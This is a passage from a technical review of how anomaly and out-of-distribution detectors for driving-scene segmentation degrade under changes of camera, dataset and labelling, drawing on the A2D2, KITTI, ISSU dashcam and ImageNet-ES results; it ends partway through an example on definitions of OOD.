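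For PSPNet, AUROC falls from 0.89 on Cityscapes to 0.76 on KITTI validation and 0.64 on A2D2. The score is therefore worse at ranking errors above correct pixels on both datasets, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

Coverage falls far more steeply, from 99.2% to 0.27% on A2D2, partly because PSPNet makes more errors (1 − mIoU is 41% on A2D2 and 27% on KITTI validation) and partly because the score is worse at detecting them. On several test sets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because it removed correct pixels rather than wrong ones. Henriksson and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting.

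The ResNet101 DeepLab is slightly less accurate than PSPNet on Cityscapes but more accurate on every other test set. On A2D2, its mIoU is 9.4 points higher, and it keeps 42.7% of the pixels at 15% risk, while PSPNet keeps almost none. It would reach 50% coverage at 15.24% risk, so a slightly looser limit would have made A2D2 in-distribution for this network. On BDD100K, even DeepLab would need a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half of the pixels.

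The MobileNet DeepLab did worse. It kept 46.4% of the pixels on KITTI validation, just short of the requirement, and its AUROC on the Israeli images was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

So accuracy on Cityscapes poorly predicted which network would perform best on the other datasets. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared many segmentation networks under domain shift and similarly found that those whose uncertainty best identified their own errors on familiar data were not the best at it on unfamiliar data.

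### Why A2D2 fared worse than KITTI

The results on A2D2 were poor, which surprised Henriksson and colleagues. A2D2 looks like the easier test because it was recorded in Germany, like KITTI, and its images are much closer in size to those of Cityscapes. Henriksson and colleagues also describe its camera as forward-looking.

Image shape and resolution are unlikely to be the main reason. KITTI images are 3.7 times as wide as they are high, compared with 2 times for Cityscapes and 1.6 for A2D2, and they have a quarter as many pixels as Cityscapes images. If shape or resolution mattered most, results should have been worse on KITTI than on A2D2.

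Differences in labels are a more likely explanation. Before scoring the networks, Henriksson and colleagues changed only the names of the classes. A2D2 has a separate class for drivable cobblestone, so a network that classifies cobblestone as road may be marked wrong. They say they neglected this difference and that it seems to have hurt the results more than they expected.

The labels differ on more than cobbles. *A2D2* (Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues, 2020) lists separate classes for solid lines, dashed lines and zebra crossings, but none for buses, trains or riders, which are all Cityscapes classes. Because mIoU gives each of the 19 classes equal weight, one class that can never match lowers the score by up to 5.3 points.

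Label differences can lower the AUROC too, without any change in the camera. A cobbled pixel that the network confidently calls road gets a low anomaly score, and the evaluation then counts it as an error that the score missed. Suppose that genuine errors on A2D2 are as easy to find as on KITTI validation, with an AUROC of 0.76, and that the false errors have the same scores as correct pixels, which gives 0.5. If a fraction $q$ of all errors are false, the overall AUROC is

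$$0.76(1-q) + 0.5q$$

This equals PSPNet's 0.64 when $q$ is 0.46, so labelling could explain the whole gap between the two datasets only if it caused nearly half of the recorded errors.

In his thesis, Henriksson concludes that consistent annotation matters more than where or how the images were gathered, and he likens tests across differently labelled datasets to comparing apples with oranges. The BDD100K results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. BDD100K has the same classes as Cityscapes, but PSPNet's mIoU is 12.5 points lower on its American images than on A2D2, and the AUROC is about the same. However, annotators can apply the same classes differently, and BDD100K also differs in country and camera angle, since some of its images do not face forward.

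*Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) also tests the move from Cityscapes to BDD, and its results suggest that the look of the images matters too. The calibration error of a DeepLab v3+ network (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 1.49 on Cityscapes to 9.55 on BDD. Varying the colours or textures of the training images hardly affected performance on the original dataset but improved both accuracy and calibration under domain shift. This variation does not change street layouts or labels, so appearance probably causes part of the loss. A camera affects appearance, but so do weather, light and local building materials.

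A2D2 also has a camera difference that the 2023 paper does not discuss. Geyer and colleagues report that 31,448 of its 41,277 labelled images come from the front-centre camera. The other 9,829 (24%) come from five fisheye cameras with a 120-degree field of view, three of which face left, right and backwards. Henriksson and colleagues list the same total, so they apparently tested on images from all six cameras.

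We can roughly estimate how much the fisheye images could explain by assuming that the front-centre images did as well as the KITTI validation images, and that the overall result is a weighted average of the fisheye and front-centre results.

| Network | Fisheye mIoU needed to explain the A2D2 result | Fisheye AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 16% | 0.26 |
| ResNet101 DeepLab | 50% | 0.37 |

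An mIoU of 50% on sideways fisheye views is believable, so these views could account for DeepLab's lower accuracy on A2D2 than on KITTI. The other three figures are much less believable, since an AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks errors worse than chance. Neither metric averages in exactly this way, but results on the front-centre images were probably worse than on KITTI too.

The front-centre camera has no windscreen in front of it, and its colour filter has red, clear and blue pixels but no green ones, so the ISP has to estimate green from the other channels. Either difference could change the colours or sharpness of the network's input, and the experiment gives no way to separate their effects from those of the labels. Privacy blurring is a less likely cause. Geyer and colleagues trained one network on images with blurred faces and number plates and another on the originals, and the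 first reached an mIoU of 70.9% and the second 71.0%.

The scenes differ as well. A2D2 includes motorways and country roads, while Cityscapes shows dense urban traffic.

A2D2 may also be harder for any network to segment. The 71.0% above comes from a PSPNet trained on A2D2 itself, with its classes merged to resemble those of Cityscapes. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLab reached 68.8%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two evaluations used different class lists and different images, but they suggest that much of DeepLab's drop from 81.0% on Cityscapes is due to difficult data rather than an unfamiliar camera. Neither study reports the AUROC of a network trained on A2D2, so we can't make the same comparison for the anomaly score.

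KITTI comes closest to isolating the change of camera, because its labels build on the Cityscapes scheme and its streets are in the same country. Moving to a new German city seems to lower AUROC only slightly. PSPNet's AUROC was 0.92 on the Cityscapes training images and 0.89 on the validation images, which show other cities. On KITTI validation, PSPNet's AUROC was another 0.13 lower, and DeepLab's fell by 0.09. The camera may well account for much of the drop on KITTI. But all the KITTI images come from Karlsruhe, whose streets may be unusual, and KITTI's annotators may have drawn boundaries differently.

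### Separating the camera from the rest

Henriksson and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because the datasets differ in sensors, scenes and image quality and the networks were trained on only one of them. They suggest retraining with images from different datasets. One way to do this would be to train one network on Cityscapes and another on A2D2, then test each on both, much as Liu and colleagues did with simulated cameras. Poor results on A2D2 from both networks would mean that the data is hard, while poor results from only the Cityscapes network would mean that the data is unfamiliar to it. Even then, the datasets would still differ in location and labels as well as camera.

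*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* instead creates its OOD images artificially, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are alterations designed to mislead a network. Distance-based OOD detectors performed best overall. However, the benchmark did not include a change of camera, and it counts every altered image as OOD. Flagging a change in appearance therefore counts as correct even when the street contains nothing unknown, whereas it would be a false alarm if the change came from a new camera.

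## The Indian-roads test: a dashcam in place of the training cameras

Henriksson and colleagues measured how well an anomaly score finds a network's own mistakes, whereas Laskar, Vojir and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, measured how well it finds unknown objects, such as tyres, animals and piles of stones. Their dataset of Indian roads, ISSU, has two test sets, one from the same sources as the training images and one from a consumer dashcam. Both follow the same labelling rules, so testing an ISSU-trained network on the dashcam images changes the camera without changing the country or the list of classes.

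### What ISSU contains

| Part | Labelled images | Source | Unknown objects | Low light or bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,436 | IDD and IDD-AW | No | 746 (22%) |
| Static test | 980 | IDD and IDD-AW | Yes | 132 (13%) |
| Dashcam test | 1,140 | 103 clips from IDD-X | Yes | 270 (24%) |

The three sources are older Indian driving datasets. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) contains images from one forward camera of a stereo pair, taken in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad and averaging 1678 × 968 pixels. *IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023) covers rain, fog, snow and low light, recorded with an industrial camera whose prism separates visible light from near-infrared. ISSU leaves out the snow scenes because they contain no anomalies. The dashcam clips come from *IDD-X* (Parikh, Saluja and colleagues, 2024) and were filmed around Hyderabad at 2560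 × 1440 pixels and 25 frames per second.

Each dashcam clip follows an unknown object for about 8.5 seconds. Laskar and colleagues labelled roughly ten frames per clip, spaced so that the object appears at a range of distances.

The known classes are the 19 of Cityscapes. An anomaly is an object outside these classes that lies on the road or within two metres of it. Indian roads often have no clear edge, so the drivable strip beside the asphalt counts as road. Auto-rickshaws and banners are also outside the 19 classes, but they are so common in India that the annotators marked them as void. The evaluation skips them, along with anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels.

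Laskar and colleagues score every method in two ways. The whole-scene protocol counts all pixels except void ones, so a false alarm on a shopfront or a tree lowers the score. The road-only protocol counts only road and anomaly pixels.

### The methods

PixOOD evaluates each location in the image separately. It takes features from DINOv2, a vision foundation model, and uses a statistical test to check whether they fit the known classes.

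EAM, RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that first proposes masks, each meant to cover one object or region, and then classifies each mask as a whole. EAM gives every mask an anomaly score and combines the scores at each pixel. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) gives high scores to regions that fit none of the known classes. UNO adds a class for unknown objects and combines that class's output with the network's uncertainty about the known classes.

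Some methods also train on auxiliary outlier images, which show objects outside the known classes. This is known as outlier exposure. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) divides pixel-level methods mainly by whether they use it and whether they keep the segmentation network frozen. The network learns what unknown objects can look like from the outlier images, but only from the examples someone chose. Laskar and colleagues ran RbA and EAM both with and without outlier images, PixOOD only without them, and UNO only with them.

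### Training source against test camera

Laskar and colleagues trained the methods once on ISSU and once on Cityscapes, then ran both versions on both test sets. The table shows the whole-scene results for RbA with outlier images, as percentages.

| RbA with outlier images | Static test images | Dashcam frames |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ISSU | AP 79.1, FPR95 3.9 | AP 37.7, FPR95 29.4 |
| Trained on Cityscapes | AP 56.4, FPR95 80.7 | AP 24.6, FPR95 91.6 |

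Switching to the dashcam lowers AP by 41 points for the version trained on ISSU. Training on German instead of Indian streets lowers AP by 23 points on the static images. With both changes, AP is 24.6%, well above the chance level of about 1.4% on the dashcam frames.

The other three methods also do worse on the dashcam frames, though by different amounts.

| Method | Trained on | AP static | AP dashcam | FPR95 static | FPR95 dashcam | mIoU static | mIoU dashcam |
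|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | ISSU | 20.3 | 6.2 | 39.4 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 55.1 |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 11.4 | 4.8 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| EAM, no outlier images | ISSU | 77.1 | 45.2 | 5.9 | 92.9 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
| EAM, no outlier images | Cityscapes | 51.5 | 30.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 65.6 | 56.0 |
| UNO, with outlier images | ISSU | 71.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 59.0 |
| UNO, with outlier images | Cityscapes | 55.5 | 37.2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 68.1 | 57.4 |

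The anomaly score depends on the perception network, which also segments the known classes less accurately on the dashcam frames. For RbA trained on ISSU, mIoU drops from 72.9% to 57.8%, and EAM and UNO lose about as much.

Training with outlier images lowered EAM's AP on the dashcam frames from 45.2% to 38.7% and left its AP on the static images almost unchanged, at 76.8%. It raised RbA's AP on the dashcam frames by about one point and lowered its FPR95 there from 94.9% to 29.4%.

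UNO has a higher AP on the Indian dashcam frames after training on the German streets of Cityscapes than after training on ISSU. But at a threshold that flags 5% of known content, the version trained on ISSU catches 84.8% of anomalous pixels, compared with 70.3% for the version trained on Cityscapes.

The two measures give conflicting results because anomalies are so rare. At a 5% false positive rate, UNO's precision is already down to 19%, meaning that only 19% of the pixels it flags are anomalous. AP mostly reflects performance at stricter thresholds. The version trained on ISSU probably has more false alarms among its highest scores but ranks most of the anomalies better. Which version is preferable depends on how many false alarms are acceptable in the car.

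### Why FPR95 jumps while most anomalies stay visible

EAM's FPR95 rises from 5.9% to 92.9%, but most anomalies still stand out. With 5% of known content flagged, EAM without outlier images catches 81.8% of anomalous pixels on the dashcam frames, compared with 94.4% on the static images. The high FPR95 comes from a small group of anomalies that do not stand out.

Suppose a method scores nearly all anomalous pixels above all known content but mistakes a few for ordinary road and gives them the lowest scores in the test set. If these few are 4% of the anomalous pixels, a threshold can catch 95% without including them, and FPR95 is zero. If they are 6%, the threshold has to drop below the score of every known pixel, and FPR95 is 100%. AP differs by only about two points between the two cases.

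Laskar and colleagues found this pattern in the versions of RbA and UNO trained on Cityscapes. Both caught 80% of anomalous pixels at a false positive rate of 15% or less. Beyond that, lowering the threshold caught almost no more anomalous pixels until it had flagged a large share of the known content. In example images, whole objects or large parts of them went undetected. Mask-based methods may be especially prone to this, because the pixels in a mask receive similar scores and the network tends to detect or miss a whole object.

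A few scenes can therefore determine the FPR95. The dashcam set has only 103 clips, and if each contributed the same number of anomalous pixels, five missed objects would use up nearly all of the 5% that the metric allows a method to miss. Objects that fill much of the frame count for more. The static images showed a similar effect. RbA without outlier images had an FPR95 of 73.4% overall but 5.6% in clear daylight, so the high overall rate came almost entirely from the 132 images with poor light or weather.

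The perception system's output depends on the threshold applied to these scores. Laskar and colleagues also report a version of mIoU that counts a known pixel as wrong if the method flags it as an anomaly. For EAM on the dashcam frames, it is 55.5% at the threshold that flags 5% of known content, close to the ordinary mIoU of 59.1%. At the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies, it is 6.1%, because the method then flags almost the whole street.

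Both thresholds come from the labelled dashcam frames. The benchmark includes no results for the methods at a threshold carried over from the static images, which the engineer with two cars would use.

### On the road surface alone

The differences between methods change when the evaluation includes only road and anomalies. The table shows results after training on ISSU. JSR-Net and DaCUP are two more pixel-level methods, both based on reconstruction.

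| Method | Scoring | Outlier images | AP static | AP dashcam | FPR95 static | FPR95 dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | Pixel | No | 93.1 | 83.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| JSR-Net | Pixel | No | 85.7 | 52.1 | 8.4 | 26.5 |
| DaCUP | Pixel | No | 85.5 | 56.8 | 100 | 100 |
| EAM | Mask | No | 94.5 | 70.0 | 2.2 | 98.1 |
| RbA | Mask | Yes | 95.8 | 57.2 | 1.7 | 33.7 |
| UNO | Mask | Yes | 94.0 | 56.1 | 1.2 | 92.3 |

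PixOOD is the weakest of the four main methods on whole scenes but the best on the dashcam frames. Its AP falls by 10 points, while EAM's falls by 24.5 and RbA's by 38.6. The training source also makes little difference to PixOOD's results. When trained on Cityscapes, it scores 92.3% on the static images and 84.3% on the dashcam frames.

AP is higher on the road than over whole scenes partly because anomalies make up a larger share of the pixels. Leaving out buildings, trees and vehicles removes many known pixels but no anomalous ones. FPR95 does not depend on the share of anomalous pixels, but PixOOD's FPR95 on the static images is also lower on the road, at 4.3% compared with 39.4% over whole scenes, so its false alarms must lie mostly off the road.

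Laskar and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the similarity of road surfaces across domains. Asphalt is fairly uniform, so a new camera changes most of it in much the same way. If the scores of all road pixels move together, they can still stay below the scores of the objects. Across a whole street, the same blur or colour shift may affect shop signs, foliage, crowds and shadows differently, and a few of these can end up with higher scores than a real anomaly.

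Scoring by pixel may also help because a mask-based network must group pixels into regions before it can score them. If the dashcam weakens the border between a grey stone and grey asphalt, the network may include the stone in the road's mask and give both a low anomaly score. PixOOD can detect unfamiliar texture inside the stone without finding its outline.

But JSR-Net and DaCUP also score by pixel, and their AP falls by 33.6 and 28.7 points, so pixel-level scoring alone is evidently not enough to prevent a large drop. PixOOD takes its features from a large DINOv2 network, while JSR-Net and DaCUP extend an older segmentation network. Of the mask-based methods, EAM and UNO share a different feature extractor, and RbA uses a smaller version of it. The benchmark compares complete systems, so PixOOD's advantage on the dashcam could come from its features, its scoring or both.

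PixOOD also performs poorly on anomalies that appear very large in the frame, which are often objects the car is about to reach. The road-only AP does not show this weakness. On the dashcam frames, PixOOD's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for whole objects, is 63.1% for large anomalies but only 9.1% for very large ones. EAM with outlier images scores 60% and 47.9%.

### Testing the explanation of sensor quality

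Laskar and colleagues attribute the results on the dashcam frames to differences in sensor quality. They say consumer dashcams may produce poorer images, for example because of firmware problems, and cite a user forum about one model, but they do not measure sharpness, noise or compression. A dashcam frame has 2.3 times as many pixels as the average IDD image, so a low pixel count cannot explain the results. A poor lens, strong video compression or reflections in the windscreen could still remove detail. Varma and colleagues mention reflections and raindrops on the glass as reasons why BDD100K, which also uses dashcams, is difficult.

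The two test sets differ in several other ways, and the published figures allow rough checks on some of them.

#### Light and weather

Low-light or bad-weather scenes are nearly twice as common among the dashcam frames. Laskar and colleagues also report results for clear daylight alone, again for whole scenes after training on ISSU.

| Method | AP static, daylight | AP dashcam, daylight | FPR95 static, daylight | FPR95 dashcam, daylight |
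|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 34.2 | 16.1 | 32.5 | 53.6 |
| EAM, no outlier images | 77.7 | 47.5 | 5.1 | 95.6 |
| RbA, with outlier images | 79.6 | 40.8 | 3.4 | 23.0 |
| UNO, with outlier images | 71.7 | 31.8 | 2.8 | 41.8 |

In daylight, RbA's AP still drops by 39 points, compared with 41 across all conditions. Poor light therefore explains little of the drop in AP. It matters more for UNO's FPR95 on the dashcam frames, which is 41.8% in daylight and 89.7% overall.

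In ISSU's static images, the effect of poor light is hard to separate from that of a change of camera, because many of the scenes with rain, fog and low light come from IDD-AW. The "training camera" is therefore at least two cameras. Shaik and colleagues found that a network trained on IDD reached an mIoU of 73% on IDD but 54% on IDD-AW, where a network trained on IDD-AW reached 64%. Weather accounts for some of the difference between the two sources. ISSU networks are trained on images from both, which may make them more tolerant of a third camera than networks trained on one camera alone.

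#### The share of anomalous pixels

Anomalies cover 2.18% of all pixels in the static set and 1.20% in the dashcam set. This lowers AP even for an OOD detector that ranks pixels equally well in both. At any threshold,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{anomalous pixels}}{\text{known pixels}} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of anomalous pixels caught and FPR the share of known pixels flagged. Known pixels cover 89.6% of the static images and 85.6% of the dashcam frames, so the first ratio on the right falls from 0.0243 to 0.0140, a factor of 0.58. If TPR and FPR stay the same, a precision of 79.1% becomes 68.6%.

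AP averages precision over all levels of recall. For a given average, this relation lowers AP most when precision is the same at every level. Even in that case, the rarer anomalies would lower RbA's AP only from 79.1% to 68.6%. AP actually falls to 37.7%, so at least 31 of the 41 points lost must have another cause. FPR95 does not depend on how common anomalies are, and its rise from 3.9% to 29.4% confirms that the ranking got worse.

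#### The size of the objects

The dashcam clips show each object as the car approaches it, so their mix of object sizes differs from that of single images. Laskar and colleagues report F1 separately for four size bands, from very small to very large.

| Method | Test set | Very small | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | Static | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| PixOOD | Dashcam | 14.6 | 44.3 | 63.1 | 9.1 |
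| RbA, with outlier images | Static | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| RbA, with outlier images | Dashcam | 6.5 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| UNO, with outlier images | Static | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| UNO, with outlier images | Dashcam | 35.2 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 41.9 |

RbA does worse on the dashcam in every size band, so a different mix of object sizes cannot fully explain its decline. UNO hardly changes except on very large objects. Each of these covers many pixels, so missing them greatly lowers pixel-level metrics such as AP. UNO's fall in AP from 71.4% to 30.4% may come partly from nearby objects that fill much of the frame, as well as from any general loss of image quality.

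#### Difficult images or an unfamiliar camera

Liu and colleagues also trained on the second camera, so they could separate the effect of an unfamiliar camera from the effect of poor images. ISSU has no dashcam training set, but the networks trained on Cityscapes allow a weaker check, because their training data came from neither the static cameras nor the dashcam. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, their performance should drop less from the static-camera test set to the dashcam test set than that of the networks trained on ISSU, for which only the dashcam is unfamiliar.

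| Method | Fall in AP, trained on ISSU | Fall in AP, trained on Cityscapes | mIoU points lost, trained on ISSU | mIoU points lost, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outlier images | 52% | 56% | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| EAM, no outlier images | 41% | 41% | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| UNO, with outlier images | 57% | 33% | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| PixOOD | 69% | 58% | 10.7 | 7.6 |

Drops in AP here are relative to the score on the static images. RbA and EAM lose about the same share of their AP whichever dataset the network was trained on, while UNO and PixOOD lose more after training on ISSU. The networks trained on ISSU also lose 11 to 15 points of mIoU, which is one to five points more than their counterparts lose.

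This suggests that much of the decline comes from the dashcam frames being difficult in general. Blur, compression or hard scenes would all make them difficult, so poor sensor quality remains a plausible cause, but retraining on dashcam images would then recover only some of the loss. The comparison assumes that the dashcam images resemble Cityscapes as much as the static ones do. If they resemble it less, the networks trained on Cityscapes also face a larger shift, and the calculation understates the effect of unfamiliarity. Weaker networks also have less accuracy to lose.

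A result from Varma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared networks on 16 classes that several datasets share. A network trained on IDD had an mIoU of 70% on IDD and 44% on BDD100K, a fall of 26 points. A network trained on BDD100K reached only 60% on BDD100K, so about ten of those points remain even when the network has been trained on the camera and the country. The other 16 points combine the effects of the camera, American streets and different annotators.

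#### How the clips were chosen

IDD images come from long drives, with more frames from crowded places such as junctions. For IDD-X, Parikh and colleagues had annotators look for moments when the driver slowed down or swerved because of something on the road. Laskar and colleagues then picked videos with the same kinds of anomaly as their static set. If they drew on those moments, the dashcam set contains more blocked lanes and close encounters than ordinary driving would. The dashcam's field of view and mounting probably also differ from the other cameras', which would change where objects appear and how large they look. No published figure allows a correction for these differences.

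Light and rarity together explain less than half of RbA's decline, and the camera probably contributes to the rest. Calculating its share would require recordings of the same streets through both cameras, or at least a network trained on dashcam images.

### A later method that loses little on the dashcam

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) tested a new method on the same two sets. SAFe takes features from two frozen networks of the DINOv3 family, the successor to DINOv2. For each known class, it learns how probable a given feature vector is, and it gives a location a high anomaly score if its features are improbable under all the classes. A separate segmentation model, SAM3, then divides the image into segments, and SAFe gives every pixel in a segment the segment's average score. Finally, SAM3 searches for road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky by name, and SAFe gives everything it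 finds the lowest score in the image.

| Trained on | Protocol | AP static | AP dashcam | FPR95 static | FPR95 dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSU | Whole scene | 58.8 | 54.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| ISSU | Road only | 95.8 | 87.4 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Cityscapes | Whole scene | 32.1 | 28.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes | Road only | 93.8 | 85.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

After training on ISSU, SAFe loses fewer than five points of whole-scene AP on the dashcam. Anomalies are rarer in the dashcam images, which alone could have lowered AP by up to 14 points, so SAFe's ranking may not have worsened at all. Its FPR95 barely changes. Training on Cityscapes instead of ISSU lowers its AP on the static images by 27 points. The change of training source therefore harmed SAFe more than the change of test camera did, while the reverse was true for RbA. Despite any flaws, the dashcam images evidently retain enough information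 to find most of the anomalies.

SAFe is more stable, but its AP on the static images is 20 points below RbA's 79.1%, so an engineer who never changes the camera would have reason to prefer RbA. SAFe's mIoU for the known classes also falls on the dashcam, from 64.5% to 56.7%, a drop about half the size of RbA's.

SAFe and PixOOD both use features from a frozen vision foundation model, and both hold up well on the road. The features alone may not explain this, since PixOOD's whole-scene AP still fell by more than two thirds. SAFe's result might instead come from its last step. If SAM3 recognises asphalt in a dashcam frame, SAFe gives the asphalt the lowest score however unusual its features are, which would hide a sensor shift in the underlying scores.

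Delić and colleagues tested the SAM3 steps on other road images, where adding them to PixOOD cut its FPR95 from 27.9% to 14.9% and raised its AP from 66.4% to 77.8%. They did not repeat this test on ISSU, so it is unknown how much of SAFe's stability comes from the suppression. The suppression could also hide real anomalies on Indian roads, because ISSU counts deep potholes as anomalies and SAFe would erase the score of any pothole that SAM3 classified as road.

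SAFe is also slow. It takes 7.7 seconds to process an image of 1024 × 2048 pixels on a workstation graphics card, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in 7.7 seconds.

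## Experiments that change only the camera's settings or condition

The two ISSU test sets show different streets, so some doubt remains about how much of the loss the dashcam caused. Researchers can reduce that doubt in a laboratory by photographing the same picture repeatedly and changing only the camera's settings and the light. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with a real camera to produce ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 photographs. They then ran five OOD detectors on it.

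### The ImageNet-ES testbed

A Canon camera photographed a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps. The screen displayed 2,000 photographs, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes, and the camera captured each one with the lamps on and with them off. Half of the pictures form a validation set and half a test set. For the test pictures, the camera used every combination of three ISO values (the sensor's gain), three shutter times and three apertures.

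| Setting | Values in the test set | Brightest relative to darkest |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 250, 2,000, 16,000 | 64 times |
| Shutter time | 1/1000, 1/60, 1/4 second | 250 times |
| Aperture | f/16, f/9, f/5 | about 10 times |

Photographing 1,000 pictures with the 27 combinations of manual settings in two lighting conditions gives 54,000 images. Five automatic-exposure shots of each picture in each lighting condition add another 10,000. The validation set uses 64 combinations of manual settings and has 138,000 images.

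These settings cover an extreme range. Multiplying the three ratios gives a factor of about 160,000 between the brightest and darkest combinations of settings, so a picture can come out almost white or almost black. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some images have lost the features a network needs. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that ISO values in the validation set reach 12,800, compared with a maximum of 3,200 in a collection of Flickr photographs.

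One camera with one lens took every image in ImageNet-ES, so the dataset can't show the effect of a different lens, colour filter or ISP. The pictures it photographed were flat and still, so a slow shutter adds no motion blur and the aperture hardly affects which parts are in focus. The settings mainly change brightness and noise.

The table shows how often three networks named the object correctly, in percent. The last column uses the manual setting with the highest accuracy, which Baek and colleagues identified from the test labels.

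| Network | Original files | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

At the best setting, ResNet-50 loses only six points relative to the original files, so photographing a screen does little harm in itself. Most of its 54-point loss under automatic exposure must come from the camera's automatic settings. A person looking at the images would not have predicted which settings worked best, since some captures from the best settings looked washed out and some from the worst were easier to read.

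None of the ImageNet-ES images is a driving scene, which limits how well the results apply to cars. Each image has one label, whereas anomaly segmentation has to find a small object among large areas of familiar content. A road can also be in sun and deep shade at once, and makers of car cameras tune automatic exposure for such scenes. Experiments on ImageNet-ES can show that camera settings alone disturb anomaly scores, and which kinds of score they disturb most, but they don't provide an estimate of how large the effect would be in a car.

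### What the anomaly scores did

Baek and colleagues tested the five OOD detectors on EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier. Maximum softmax and ODIN use the class probabilities. The other three, ReAct, ASH and ViM, are more recent. ReAct caps unusually strong feature responses before computing a score. ASH removes most of the responses and adjusts the rest. ViM combines the class outputs with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

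On ordinary image files, the scores clearly separated the known classes from photographs of textures, which belong to none of those classes. The scores for the ImageNet-ES images, which all show known classes, spread across the whole range between the two groups. A threshold that accepted all of these images would also accept many textures.

Baek and colleagues then averaged the anomaly scores for each of the 54 combinations of setting and light and compared them with the network's accuracy. With maximum softmax and ODIN, the score tended to rise as accuracy fell, as desired. This relationship was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM's scores dropped sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many images that the network misclassified.

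Baek and colleagues attribute ViM's errors to its inability to recognise unseen features in the shifted images. The errors may also arise because distances shrink, as they can with blur. An almost black image has little contrast, so it activates the network's features only weakly, which also shrinks the part of the feature vector that ViM uses as evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. Whatever the cause, a camera that fails this way would produce fewer alarms as its images got worse.

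The ranking of methods reversed on five datasets of unknown classes. ViM did best on these datasets, but maximum softmax, ODIN and ReAct had beaten both ViM and ASH on the camera settings. The images of unknown classes were not rephotographed in the testbed, so the experiment can't show whether an unknown object seen through a changed camera would still score higher than familiar content seen through the same camera.

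### Whether sensor shift should count as OOD

All 54,000 manual test captures come from pictures of known classes, and EfficientNet-B0 misclassified about 22,600 of them. Researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" means, and whether an OOD detector should flag the misclassified captures depends on the definition.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count an image of a known class as in-distribution whatever the camera, lighting or style. They argue that networks should generalise beyond their training images, and that a benchmark works against this goal if it rewards an OOD detector for rejecting every change of appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, also treats such images as in-distribution.

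An experiment with digits supports this view. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested whether OOD detectors could tell digits from letters. When only MNIST digits counted as familiar, an energy score, which combines the raw outputs for all classes, had an AUROC of 0.997. When digits from two other sources, including photographs of house numbers, also counted as familiar, the AUROC fell to 0.255, which means that a random letter got a higher anomaly score than a random digit only about a quarter of the time. The AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 0.888 to 0.325.

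A further test explains the near-perfect starting point. Yang, Zhou and Liu built a score only from the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer responses, which capture an image's style but almost none of its content. On the original task, this score reached an AUROC of 0.998. An OOD detector can therefore do extremely well on such a benchmark by recognising where the images came from, without learning anything about digits and letters. In a car, the same detector would flag images from the second camera as OOD.

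They also describe a medical case that is closer to a change of camera. A network trained to find signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source is given chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines. Rejecting these would make the system useless outside the place its training data came from. When these X-rays counted as in-distribution and CT scans and bone X-rays were the unknown classes, maximum softmax had an average AUROC of 0.217.

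Averly and Chao (2023) argue instead, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, that an OOD detector should flag the inputs that the deployed network gets wrong, whatever the cause. They reason that people want OOD detection because a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs are unreliable. Under this model-specific definition, a known object that the network misclassifies should be flagged along with unknown objects. For example, the detector should flag a pedestrian if overexposure makes the network label her as road, even though she is technically in-distribution.

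ImageNet-ES is the best evidence for this view because its images range from clear to unreadable. It makes little sense for a detector to accept an almost black photograph just because the screen being photographed showed a dog. Baek and colleagues conclude that the model-specific definition suits their data better than labelling every image OOD or every image in-distribution.

The choice can change whether the same alarm counts as correct. An example uses three hypothetical OOD detectors and the 10,000 captures made with automatic exposure, of which ResNet-50 classified 3,220 correctly and 6,780 wrongly.

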